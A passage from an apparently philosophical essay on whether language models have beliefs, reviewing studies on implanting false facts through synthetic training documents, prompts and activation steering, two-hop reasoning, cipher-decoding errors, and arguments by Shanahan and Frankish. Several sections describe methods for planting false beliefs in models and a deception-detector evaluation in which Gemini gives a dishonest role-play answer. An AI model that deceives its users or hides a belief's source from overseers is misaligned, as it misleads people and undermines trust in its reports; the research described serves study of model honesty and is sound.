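They propose that researchers begin by studying how behaviour changes across settings. For a language model, they treat the conversation as the setting. Researchers can vary the model's training and standing instructions, the wording and purpose of the prompts, the tools available to it, and how much of the earlier conversation it can use. To find out whether a model believes that a mushroom is poisonous, we could change how harmful a mistake would be while keeping the evidence the same, and then change the evidence while keeping the harm the same.

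This is a good way to tell belief from acceptance, and probes could be part of it. Sturgeon and colleagues used both with a stronger form of character training. In Llama, the trained characters defended their period's false beliefs 62% of the time when challenged, and their answers to further questions were consistent with those beliefs 70% of the time. Yet the probe's score for the same beliefs rose by only 0.124 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that accepted the beliefs for the sake of the role would show this pattern. We might have concluded from Llama's behaviour in the role alone that it believed them.

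This comparison depends on the probe tracking belief in both settings, which is uncertain because even a short instruction can change the best direction for a probe. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore retrained their probe for each model whose weights they changed. Each retrained probe still learned from labels for what is true today, so it may track current opinion rather than what the model believes.

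### Does needing belief talk make beliefs determinate?

Even if Pylyshyn is right that we need belief talk, that need gives us no reason to choose between two assignments of belief that make the same predictions about every case. Some of their differences are harmless. Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations of a speaker to temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, which use different numbers to record the same facts. But "Austin is the capital" and "reference books say that Austin is the capital" state different facts, because the books could be wrong. To say which of these a model believes, we need a reason other than the usefulness of belief talk.

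One reply is that the state's causal history determines what it is about. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that text causes states in the model, so Goldstein and Levinstein think those states may be about cats even though the model has never met one. However, the causal chain includes both cats and text about cats, so we still have to explain why the state is about cats rather than the text. Appealing to the state's function raises a similar problem. Toads have states that help them catch flies. These states might represent flies, but some philosophers say they represent small, dark, moving objects. Both descriptions mostly applied to the same things in the toads' history, so it is hard to see how that history could favour one over the other.

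A model's training history can help decide between two readings if they differed in cases that affected training. For example, developers who reward a model for correct answers to new sums select for correctness rather than for repeating text. But if truth and expert opinion agreed in every case that affected training, the model's history gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

Testing how the model uses the state seems more promising. We could give the model survey measurements showing that a mountain is 40 metres lower than the height given in every atlas, and add that no geographer has seen them yet. The state for the atlas's figure should then change if it means "true" and stay the same if it means "experts say so". Such a test is feasible, since Poulis and colleagues cite work by Stefan Schouten and others in which adding a premise changed a probe's output for the statement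 that followed.

Tests like this can rule out many rival readings, including the ones that matter most when we rely on a model, but not readings that would lead to the same behaviour in every possible case, as Quine thought "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" would. An interpretationist can accept that there is no fact about which of these is right. A realist who wants fully determinate content has to find such a fact in the model's inner states or its history. The same indeterminacy arises for people, so it is a poor reason to deny beliefs to language models in particular.

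## Changing a model's belief by training, by examples and by steering

The people in Pylyshyn's audience had heard about his talk in different ways, which had nothing in common except what they led people to believe. There are also physically different ways to change what a language model seems to believe. Training on documents changes its weights, new text in the context window changes its input, and steering changes its activations directly. If Pylyshyn's argument applies to language models, a model that has come to believe something should behave in much the same way whichever method we used.

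### Teaching a model that cakes bake at 450°F

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways of giving Llama 3.3 70B a false belief, for example that cakes usually bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. They had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each false fact and kept the one that worked best. They also tried AlphaEdit, a method for editing facts in a model's weights. For the third method, they had another model write 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents that present the fact as true, then trained Llama on these and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They did this for 24 false facts, mostly one at a time.

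The researchers tested whether the model used a fact by setting tasks that depended on it only indirectly. For the cake fact, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how long ovens last at their usual temperature. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one.

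Prompting and document training both did well on these tasks, except that models often failed to use the most implausible facts. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. AlphaEdit did badly, often changing one consequence of a fact but not the others. The training documents were all in English, but the trained models' answers fitted the false facts just as often when the questions were in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean.

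So far, this is what Pylyshyn would expect. A system prompt and 20 million tokens of training text have little in common physically, yet both led the model to write similar oven code, which we can predict from the belief that cakes bake at 450°F.

When Slocum and colleagues challenged the models, those trained on documents usually kept to the false fact, while prompted models often gave it up. In one challenge, they told a model that its developers had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from first principles. In another, they asked it to find the errors in a passage that assumed the false fact. They also had Claude argue against the fact over four turns of conversation, and some models trained on documents tried to persuade Claude by citing details from the invented documents.

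This is the situation Kim described with jade. If we learn that the cake belief survives an argument in trained models, we can't conclude that it will survive in prompted ones. One could reply that the prompted models never believed the fact and were only going along with the prompt. There is some evidence for this. When Slocum and colleagues told models to pretend, the models showed the same pattern, doing well on direct questions and badly when told to examine their own reasoning. But if the only sign that a model was going along is that it gave in to the argument, then no result could count against the belief description.

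Truth probes could provide independent evidence of belief. When Slocum and colleagues applied ordinary probes to the implanted facts, the probes mostly classified the false statement as true and the original fact as false. However, the probes gave this result for prompted models as well as trained ones. Either the prompted models did believe the false statements until someone questioned them, or these probes detect something weaker than belief, such as what is true according to the text in the model's context.

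### Facts that did not take hold

Slocum and colleagues then looked for a probe that would separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 more that they had not implanted. They trained probes on 59 of the 60 facts and tested them on the remaining one. The results depended on how plausible the false facts were.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Could the probes detect it after document training? |
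|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training text ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025. | No, for all of these facts |
| Recent event within the period of the training text | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022. | Not for three of the five facts |
| Technical claim that sounds plausible | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air. | Yes |
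| Claim that contradicts basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. | Yes |

A detectable difference doesn't show that the model disbelieves a fact. The synthetic documents contained more words that express surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probes may have picked up traces of this. The gravity model's behaviour is stronger evidence. It used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified the law as false when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a text that stated it, and no single belief about gravity predicts both responses.

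On most of the tests, the probability that the original model gave to the false answer accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well training worked across the 24 facts. We would expect a similar pattern in people, who are harder to convince of claims they find absurd.

The models' response to warnings is harder to explain by what they believed. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. They also tried a longer notice that listed the false claims. Both notices weakened belief in the most absurd facts but had little or no effect on belief in the others. When asked, the models easily recognised that such documents were untrustworthy. A reader who understood the notice would mostly discount what followed. If we group the documents by what a sensible reader would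 believe after reading them, we will wrongly predict their effect on the model.

The variety of the documents also mattered. When Slocum and colleagues trained on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description, the model answered direct questions about the fact roughly as well as before, but did much worse on tasks that used it indirectly. A person who had read the claim in only one form could still draw conclusions from it, so describing the training text is more useful here than attributing a belief to the model. Varied documents connect the fact with many subjects, which gives the model practice in producing it in many settings.

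This doesn't show that the trained models have no beliefs. Once training has worked, we can predict how a model will use a fact by saying what it believes. But to predict whether training will work, we also need to know things about the training text that have little to do with its meaning.

### One model that accepts whatever its prompt states

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a prompt work as well as training for getting a model to believe a false fact. They trained a single model, usually a version of Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of facts, with each document's fact in a marked slot before the text. They then put a new false fact in the slot, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and questioned the model.

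An answer counted as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the slot or the prompt, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions about unfamiliar facts, 9% of the original model's answers met this standard, compared with 65% after training with 100 facts and 86% after training with 10,000. Between 100 and 10,000 facts, the gain was roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase.

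An answer may express a belief even if it names its source. A tourist who says "according to the brochure, the museum closes at five" may believe that it does, and will probably arrive before then. The original model also often acted on the stated fact, but almost always said where it had come from. The rise from 9% to 86% therefore partly measures an increase in how often the model treats the fact as something it already knew.

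The new model used most kinds of facts almost as often as models trained separately on each one, both in questions about consequences and in rough estimates. It did less well with events dated after its training text ended, which it tended to attribute to the prompt. It was also more likely to back down when a user said twice that reliable sources disagreed. Models trained on a single fact lost much of their ability to tell real things from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts, while the new model kept most of it. Nobody would predict this side effect from a belief in one false fact, so the ways of changing a belief still aren't interchangeable.

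Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the prompt. This raised its scores, but they point out that the model may only have learned not to name its source. To check, they used Gurnee and colleagues' method of finding directions for words to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" showed up in the model's middle layers while it answered. In the original model, these words showed up strongly when the fact in the slot was false. In the trained model, they showed up about as strongly for false facts as for true ones, both before and after the extra rewards. This makes it less likely that the model secretly rejected the facts, although it might represent disbelief in a way that measuring these words doesn't detect.

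They don't claim that the model believes facts about its own situation, such as whether someone is testing it. For these facts they measured only behaviour, which couldn't show whether the model believed them or was going along with them.

### Adding up examples and steering

Training a model on documents and prompting it can have similar effects even if we don't know how much of one matches a given amount of the other. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) give a formula that relates amounts of steering to numbers of examples in the prompt.

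Researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements, and it had to answer "Yes" or "No". The statements came from sets of 1,000, each built around an outlook or personality, such as the view that life has no meaning. Before the question, the researchers put up to 128 other questions with answers that fitted the outlook. They also steered the model with a vector, calculated as the average activations for one set of prompts minus the average for a contrasting set.

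Their account treats the model as weighing two hypotheses, that the target outlook applies and that it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds after some evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by how much more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on the other. If we take logarithms, the multiplication becomes addition:

log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + am

Here b is the starting log odds, N is the number of examples, m is the strength of the steering, and a is the effect of one unit of steering. The numbers γ and α set how quickly examples add up, and when α is above 0, each further example counts for less. Bigelow and colleagues treat steering as changing the model's initial odds and examples as evidence. The function σ, also used in the truth probes, turns the log odds into the probability of an answer that fits the outlook.

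Suppose that b is −4, γ and a are 1, and α is ½. The log odds are then −4 + √N + m. With nine examples and no steering, the log odds are −4 + 3 = −1, which gives a probability of 0.27. Adding one unit of steering raises the log odds to 0 and the probability to 0.5. The table gives the probability for other combinations of examples and steering.

| Number of examples | Steering of −1 | No steering | Steering of +1 |
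|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 9 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

We can also work out how many examples make the two hypotheses equally likely, by setting the log odds to 0:

N* = [−(am + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

With the same numbers, N* is 16 without steering, 9 with one unit of steering towards the outlook, and 25 with one unit against it.

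Bigelow and colleagues estimated a, b, γ and α from the model's average answers, then predicted its answers at steering strengths they had left out. Across five outlooks, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98. The correlation was 0.97 for the number of examples at which the fitting answer became the more likely one. The formula also worked on a task in which the model classified financial news as positive, neutral or negative and had to learn swapped labels from examples.

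The fit holds only for moderate steering, which usually works in just one layer or a few. In another model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. The account also doesn't explain why steering vectors made from prompts with several examples, when scaled to the same length, worked less well than vectors made from a single question.

### Is the quantity in the formula a belief?

Additivity is good evidence that examples and steering affect the same quantity. If we know the log odds, we can predict the answer without knowing how much each contributed. Pylyshyn's argument requires this kind of generalisation, and here it holds across causes that differ physically far more than a poster and a telephone call do.

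But we could call the quantity L without changing any prediction. Language models also produce additive effects easily, because the log odds of two possible answers are the difference between the scores the model gives them. If a vector always raises one score by the same amount, its effect on the log odds will be additive whether or not the model believes anything.

This explanation is too simple for the five outlooks. L is the log odds of *the answer that fits the outlook*, which was "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so a vector that merely favoured "Yes" would not have raised L overall. We have to understand a statement to know which answer fits. A classifier could sort the statements, as with crumpled shirts, but the formula for L doesn't specify how to sort them.

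The content of the supposed belief is also uncertain. If a conversation contains sixteen answers from someone who thinks life has no meaning, we have good evidence about that person but none about whether life has meaning. So if the examples are evidence, the model's belief should be about the speaker, or about which answers come next, rather than about the meaning of life. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the probability of a fitting answer equals the model's degree of belief, so we can't use their results to decide between these readings.

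Steering changes a model's answers without giving it evidence, much as an electrode might change someone's mind. We group it with the examples because of its effect on the model, and Campbell would say that such a grouping can't explain that effect. This criticism applies only partly to the formula, because we can estimate *a* from some steering strengths and then predict the effects of others. To learn whether steering produces a belief, though, we would need more than "Yes" or "No" answers. We could bring one copy of a model to certain odds with examples and another to the same odds with steering, then compare the essays they write and how they respond to objections.

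### Two facts that do not combine

If someone believes that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a town called Showing, she can normally say where Russ's spouse was born. Pylyshyn's account of his lecture audience relies on inferences like this.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested whether models can do the same. They made up 693 pairs of facts like those about Russ and Hay and trained four models on them, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. Each fact had its own training examples, in 30 wordings. For 450 pairs, they also trained the models on a question that needed both facts, so that the models could learn to combine them. They held back these questions for the other 243 pairs to test the models.

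The models answered questions about single facts almost perfectly. They also answered most of the combined questions when they wrote out their reasoning, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. In the two models whose answer probabilities the researchers could measure, the correct answer was no more probable than a random answer from the test set.

The order in which the layers store the facts doesn't seem to fully explain the failure. A model has to identify Hay before it can look up her birthplace, so the fact about the marriage must be available in an earlier layer than the fact about the birth. But if facts were scattered across layers at random, about half the pairs would be in the right order anyway. Balesni and colleagues also trained the facts about marriages into early layers and the facts about births into later ones, and this didn't help. Training the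 activations to represent the missing name didn't help either.

The same models could combine two new facts when both appeared in one training document or in the prompt. They could often combine a new fact with one from their original training, too. For instance, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language was Python, a model could often say who had created Kevin's favourite programming language. Balesni and colleagues therefore don't conclude that models can't reason without writing out the steps. They also warn that success on real facts can be misleading, because the model may have read the combined answer somewhere.

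These results are a problem for Pylyshyn's argument because the contents of the beliefs are the same throughout. Knowing that the model believes both facts isn't enough to predict whether it will answer at once. We also need to know whether the facts appeared in the same document and whether the model learned one of them in its original training. A person's belief that Hay was born in Showing doesn't normally depend on such things.

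We can keep the belief description by saying that the model has both beliefs but can't always combine them without writing out the steps. People, too, may know two facts for years before they notice what follows from them. But someone who had just answered both single questions correctly would rarely be unable to say where Russ's spouse was born. The missing inference therefore counts against treating the model's stored facts as ordinary beliefs, at least when it can't write out the steps.

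Balesni's results don't conflict with the bakery estimates, because in the bakery case the model had to combine one implanted fact with ordinary knowledge about ovens, and it could write out the steps. A harder test would be to implant the oven temperature and a new fact about how temperature affects ovens in separate documents, and then ask for the maintenance budget as a single number.

### Gemini as Qwen, and as a secret agent

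We may also be unable to tell whether a new context has changed a model's belief or only led the model to play a role. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) raise this difficulty in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* because they want examples of models that knowingly deceive. To label an answer as a lie, we have to know what the model believed when it gave the answer.

Smith and colleagues discuss an example from the MASK test of honesty. The system prompt tells a model that it is a secret agent guarding documents under the White House and that there has been a breach. The president then asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assures him that they are, but it describes its own rigid posture and steady gaze, as a novelist would. The answer is dishonest by the rules of the test, but Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini ever believed it was in that situation.

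Smith and colleagues got a different result when they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then described itself as Qwen, and they found it very hard to make it stop. Models given roles in MASK almost always dropped them when told that the role-play was over and asked about themselves. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same lasting effect, and neither did giving it a more far-fetched identity. Smith and colleagues take this as evidence that a plausible prompt can really change what the model believes about itself.

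Obedience to the system prompt can't easily explain the difference, because "pretend you are Qwen" is also an instruction in the system prompt. But the model may have learned to drop a pretence and keep a product's name when asked. A better test would look at other consequences, such as which company Gemini names when asked who would fix a fault in it.

Smith and colleagues think that document training does not remove the problem, since researchers still have to find out whether the model believes the fact or only acts as if it does. They also think that a belief's stability across contexts probably depends mostly on its content and less on how the model acquired it. The experiments with implanted facts only partly support this. Plausible facts were more stable than absurd ones, but the same facts were more stable after document training than after prompting.

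Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the system prompt said that a set of facts was false and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed that prompt, the model no longer acted as if it believed the facts. However, training on documents that only carried a warning did implant most facts. So the instruction to pretend determined whether the model learned to assert something generally or only in a role.

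### Does dependence on context count against belief?

Smith and colleagues say that language models' beliefs are much less stable than those of people or animals. They add that it is hard to infer a model's beliefs from its behaviour, because we don't know what it wants and because all it does in a conversation is say things. Yet several kinds of change with context are compatible with having beliefs.

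Some contexts give a model evidence. A model can't observe who made it, and developers often use the system prompt to tell it. If Gemini reads a credible system prompt and comes to believe that it is Qwen, it has changed its mind for a reason, just as a person might if a hospital told her it had sent her home with the wrong parents. We would predict that a good argument could change its mind back. Smith and colleagues did sometimes get Gemini to drop the new identity by presenting convincing evidence that it couldn't be Qwen.

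Other contexts may lead a model to suppose something without believing it. Chalmers counts supposing as a separate attitude, which we use, for example, to work out what would follow if it rained. Someone can suppose that it is raining to reason about a match, and still not take an umbrella. If a model only supposes that it is a secret agent, we should expect it to reason like one and to stop when the exercise ends, which is roughly what Gemini did. In such cases, the change in behaviour is a reason to attribute a supposition to the model, whose beliefs have not changed.

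The gravity model is harder to explain in either way. A request to criticise a text gives no new evidence about gravity, and the physics problems contained no instruction to suppose anything. We could say that the model believes in the inverse cube law when it solves problems and disbelieves it when it looks for errors. This description is coherent, and it would be useful if the same division appeared with other implanted facts, because we could then predict what the model would do with a new one. But if we have to add another context each time a prediction fails, we will only be listing what the model does in each setting and calling each entry a "belief".

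## Letter-shift ciphers, where word frequencies predict the errors

A belief description is little help when a model's answers change for no reason a believer would have. A statistical description that predicted such failures in advance would be a serious rival to it. The best-known evidence that statistical descriptions can do this comes from letter-shift ciphers, a kind of code children use.

A letter-shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, going back to A after Z. To decode "FDW" when the shift is 3, we count back three places from each letter and get "CAT". The same rule decodes all 25 of these ciphers, but people use some much more than others. Members of online forums hide puzzle answers with a shift of 13. Writers who explain ciphers like to use a shift of 1, or a shift of 3 because Julius Caesar used it.

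### Common shifts and likely sentences

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then one of the strongest models. They told the models the shift, showed them an example and asked them to decode 100 sentences from a news site. GPT-4 decoded 82% correctly with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13. It decoded 2% correctly with a shift of 2, and no more than 3% with any other rare shift. Trouble with spelling can't explain this, since GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly.

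Other tasks gave similar results. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on a common version of each task and on a version about as hard but much rarer in web text. The last row is a control, because people mention both ways of sorting numbers about equally often.

| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | shift of 3: 76% | shift of 2: 2% |
| Make a word from a list of words | from their first letters: 76% | from their second letters: 3% |
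| Calculate with a formula | 9/5 of a number plus 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit): 33% | 7/5 of a number plus 31: 0% |
| Sort words | alphabetical order: 80% | reverse order: 32% |
| Sort numbers | ascending order: 82% | descending order (not rare): 80% |

McCoy and colleagues then kept the shift at 13 and made the sentences less likely. They began with sentences such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some words to get "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", then shuffled the result into "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones.

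If we say that GPT-4 knows the rule for these ciphers, we have no reason to expect it to do worse on some shifts than others, or worse on shuffled sentences than on ordinary ones. Someone who can count back three letters can count back two, and the rule works equally well on nonsense. We could say instead that GPT-4 knows the rule only for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, but we could say this only after seeing the results, and it wouldn't explain why shuffled sentences are harder.

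### How next-word training leads to these errors

Both gaps are what McCoy and colleagues expected from the way developers train language models. A model meets more examples of a common cipher than of a rare one, so it should learn the common one better. It also learns which sentences people are likely to write. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer, given a coded message, is proportional to

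P(message | answer) × P(answer)

Here P(answer) is how likely the sentence is before we look at the message. Suppose the last word of "Are they now building a bridge of their ..." appears as "bjy", which stands for "owl" when the shift is 13. ("Own" would be "bja".) A perfect decoder gives "bjy" no chance of standing for "own", so it doesn't matter that "own" is the likelier word. Now suppose that a model's grasp of the cipher is slightly uncertain, and that it gives "bjy" a probability of 0.9 if the word is "owl" and 0.01 if the word is "own". If "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" in this sentence, the odds in favour of "own" are

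1,000 × 0.01 / 0.9 ≈ 11

and the model will write "own". GPT-4 did write "own" here. McCoy and colleagues had changed one word in each of their ordinary sentences, and both models wrote the likelier word more often than the correct one. A plan to "collaborate with otters" became a plan to collaborate with others, and a "beige responsibility" became a big one. This is impressive evidence for the statistical description, because it predicts which mistake the model will make.

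The less a model has learned about a cipher, the more its answer should depend on what people usually write. With a shift of 10, GPT-4 sometimes wrote a famous sentence instead of the message, such as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

The description also has exceptions. In the web text that McCoy and colleagues searched, a shift of 13 is by far the most common, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. They suggest that its training text may have contained a different mixture of documents. The model also decoded "This decision was influenced by the political climate" as "This decryption was engineered by the programming language", which is a less likely sentence than the right one. It seems to have picked up words from the instructions.

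### Is the model following a rule badly?

In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) asked GPT-4 to decode seven-letter words one letter at a time, writing down each step. This raised its average accuracy across all the shifts from almost zero to 32%. It was nearly perfect on the same problem with numbers in place of letters, so it could do the arithmetic.

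The likelihood of the answer and the frequency of the shift still mattered. For example, if the written letters were S, T, A, Z, the model might give "STAY" as its final answer. But a third influence looks more like reasoning. Apart from a peak at 13, accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, then recovered for the largest shifts. We would expect this if the model counted in whichever direction was shorter and sometimes miscounted, because moving one place forward undoes a shift of 25.

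GPT-4's mistakes support this explanation. To undo a shift of 22, one can go back 22 places or forward 4. GPT-4 often went back 4 instead, as if it had chosen the shorter route and mixed up the direction. Frequency doesn't explain that, since a shift of 4 is rare too. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that the model was reasoning, but noisily and influenced by what it had memorised.

GPT-4's reasoning seems to have depended on writing out the letters. When Prabhakar and colleagues told it to think of each letter but write a star instead, it did about as badly as when it wrote no steps.

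### What changed with reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to work through problems in a hidden chain of steps before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave it the earlier tests. o1 did about equally well with a common shift (13) and a rare one (12) when the sentences were likely, and did worse with the rare shift only when they were less likely. Even where its accuracy was the same, it often used far more steps on the rare shift, so that shift was still harder for it.

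o1 was much better than GPT-4 at rare shifts, and on easy material the rarity of the shift barely affected its accuracy. But the likelihood of the answer mattered as much as it had for GPT-4. o1 decoded 92% of the most likely sentences and 47% of the least likely, a gap of 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4.

Later work gives only indirect evidence about newer models. *CipherBank* (2025), a set of decoding problems, sorts the errors of models including o1 and DeepSeek-R1 by type. The models often got names wrong in two of the harder ciphers. Names are hard to guess from context, so this fits the statistical description, but sorting errors by type doesn't test it. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) gave models better instructions for letter shifts, which helped most with uncommon shifts and also helped some weaker reasoning models from early 2025, such as o3-mini on its low setting. Neither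 paper shows how large the effect is in the strongest models of 2026.

McCoy and colleagues suggest letting a model run computer code as one way to get rid of such errors. A few lines of Python will decode any sentence at any shift, so the whole system would be right every time, even though the language model inside it could have the same habits.

### Shanahan on the word "believes"

A well-known argument for avoiding belief talk relies on the difference between a language model and the system built around it. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) recommends that we keep reminding ourselves how these systems work before we use words such as "knows" and "believes". In the version published in 2024, he says that a user who enters the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are likely to come next in text of the kind that people write.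 The same is true of a prompt about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed, and of "Twinkle, twinkle". The first answer is a fact about the world, the second is a fact about a novel and the third is part of a rhyme, but Shanahan thinks that only the users and the people who wrote the text can tell these apart, and that the model only produces a likely continuation.

He therefore thinks that a model can have learned that "Burundi" usually completes a sentence about Rwanda's southern neighbour without knowing where Burundi is. Putting the model inside a simple chatbot doesn't change this. Someone with beliefs about the world must be able to check those beliefs against the world and change them, and a program that only exchanges text with a user can't do this.

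Shanahan allows that "belief" is less misleading for a system that looks things up and corrects itself, and still less misleading for some systems that can see or control a robot, though he remains cautious about the robots of the time. Gemini 3's apology about the date, once it could go online, is a small example of such correction. Many assistants can now search the web and run code, so his strictest conclusions no longer apply to many of the systems people call language models.

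Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, also rejects the reading that models are *just* next-word predictors and so cannot have beliefs. He says he is asking how we should use the word "belief". He thinks its original use is for creatures that can go and check whether a pot is full of water, and that we need fewer caveats as systems come closer to that.

Some of Shanahan's earlier article is harder to read as advice about which words to use. He says that whatever mechanisms a model uses to predict text, they can't in themselves be sensitive to truth. That is a claim about what happens inside the model, so we can't establish it from the fact that the model's output is a prediction. The probe that was trained on sums and then sorted true from false sentences about cities is some evidence against it.

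### What a training objective leaves open

A training objective determines which outputs get rewarded, but many different processes could produce those outputs. Developers trained Othello-GPT only to predict the next move, and it learned to do so using a representation of the board.

In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) ask why anyone who wants the most basic description of a model should stop at word prediction, when at a lower level the model only multiplies numbers. If we say that it predicts words because its developers adjusted it to do so, we should also count fine-tuning, in which they adjust it to answer questions and give advice. The paper compares this with Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers redesigned it and sold it as one.

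Shanahan had already discussed fine-tuning and thought it changed little, because a fine-tuned model still predicts likely words, though now ones that human raters would approve of. The two sides seem to agree on the facts here and differ over which description to prefer. Another of Grzankowski and colleagues' examples is more useful for our question. Suppose one model can tell us who pitched well in the 1970s but not how to whisk an egg, and another is good at baking and poor at baseball. Both predict the next word, so that description can't explain the difference. A supporter of the statistical description could reply that the models were trained on different texts. That is a good answer, but it uses much more information than "it predicts the next word".

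McCoy and colleagues don't claim that next-word prediction is all a model does. They compare their method with a familiar kind of explanation in biology. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that hides thousands of seeds a year, does better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend less on hidden food. Biologists can explain this difference by the problem the nutcracker's ancestors had to solve, but they don't conclude that the bird has no memory of where its seeds are.

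### Frankish and the chat game

The philosopher Keith Frankish readily attributes beliefs to language models but is strict about what he counts them as doing. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) adopts Dennett's interpretationist view of belief. He asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac was married, and it named Berdychiv in Ukraine. He then asked where the bride was on the wedding day, and where Sally should go to see the town where Balzac, her favourite author, was married. We can predict the gist of the answers by supposing that the model believes Balzac was married in Berdychiv. On another trial it said Paris, so the belief was not very firm.

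An intentional action also needs a desire, and Frankish calls language models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs but hardly any desires. People inform and warn one another because they have needs that they can't meet alone. A language model has no such needs, so he sees no reason to say that it wants to inform or warn anybody. He attributes just one basic desire to it, which is to play what he calls the chat game. In this game, the player receives text and has to reply as a cooperative person would, with something relevant, clear and true. On his account, a model performs only one kind of intentional action, making a move in this game. It doesn't assert, advise or apologise, even when it seems to.

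The appeal to needs proves less than Frankish wants. A chess program has no needs either, yet he attributes to it a desire to play chess because this helps us predict its moves. By that standard, we should attribute further desires to a model whenever doing so improves our predictions. He can answer that a chatbot's instructions merely change the rules of the game for one conversation, which is plausible for a system that only writes text. But he credits people with more desires because what they say fits with much else they do, and the same reasoning could apply to a system that buys stock or edits files.

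Frankish also considers whether a model might want to predict the next word instead. He rejects this because, to predict what it says about Balzac, we would have to attribute to it countless detailed beliefs about word sequences. He seems to be right about Balzac, but GPT-4's errors on the ciphers are easier to predict if we treat it as predicting the next word. A player of the chat game who knew the rule would give the true answer or admit defeat, not reply with a line from *Hamlet*. To predict GPT-4's errors, we need only know roughly how common the shift is and how likely the sentence is.

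### Slips, and what a person would do

People make mistakes of this kind too. In January many of us write last year's date, and a tired proofreader may read "otters" as "others". We explain such slips by habit and frequency rather than inferring that the writer doesn't know what year it is.

GPT-4 failed too often on rare shifts for its errors to count as slips. A person who could decode three sentences in four with a shift of 3 would not fail 98 times in 100 with a shift of 2. When GPT-4 had to answer without writing out the steps, it didn't know the general rule in any useful sense, and we should withdraw the claim that it did rather than excuse its errors as slips. For o1, that excuse is reasonable. It decoded nearly all the likely sentences with both the rare and the common shift, and its errors were concentrated where a strong expectation conflicted with the rule.

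We can also check the excuse, as we should be able to if belief laws hold only "other things being equal". Before testing the model, we can count how often a shift appears in web text and measure how likely a sentence is. McCoy and colleagues used an older model, GPT-2, to measure how likely their sentences were. In o1's case, word frequencies explain the exceptions to the belief description, much as a magnet explains why an iron pendulum swings at the wrong rate.

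We can't tell from word frequencies which of countless likely sentences a message contains, so to predict what o1 will write when it succeeds, we have to decode the message ourselves. The decoding rule is stated only in terms of letters, so we can predict the successes without belief talk too. Neither the rule nor the frequencies involve any contents, and together they cover new messages and several different models, which the list of verb tenses for OLMo2-1B could not do.

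Pylyshyn can accept this, because he allows that some regularities in behaviour don't depend on beliefs, as in his example of alcohol and reaction times. His claim concerns cases more like the questions about Balzac's wedding, where the model adjusts its answers to suit differently worded questions and no rule about letters predicts those answers.

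## Predicting decisions from one inferred degree of belief

If ChatGPT believes that Balzac was married in Berdychiv, we can predict roughly how it will answer several questions. Frankish did not measure how often such predictions succeed, but Smolin and Wilder did so for degrees of belief. They asked nine language models for many different judgements about the same uncertain fact and tested whether a single number, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, predicted all of them.

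### Sixteen questions about one patient

One of the prompts describes a 70-year-old man with no history of high blood pressure, diabetes or heart disease, who takes some exercise and has a body mass index of 24.4. The model has to judge whether he has chronic kidney disease.

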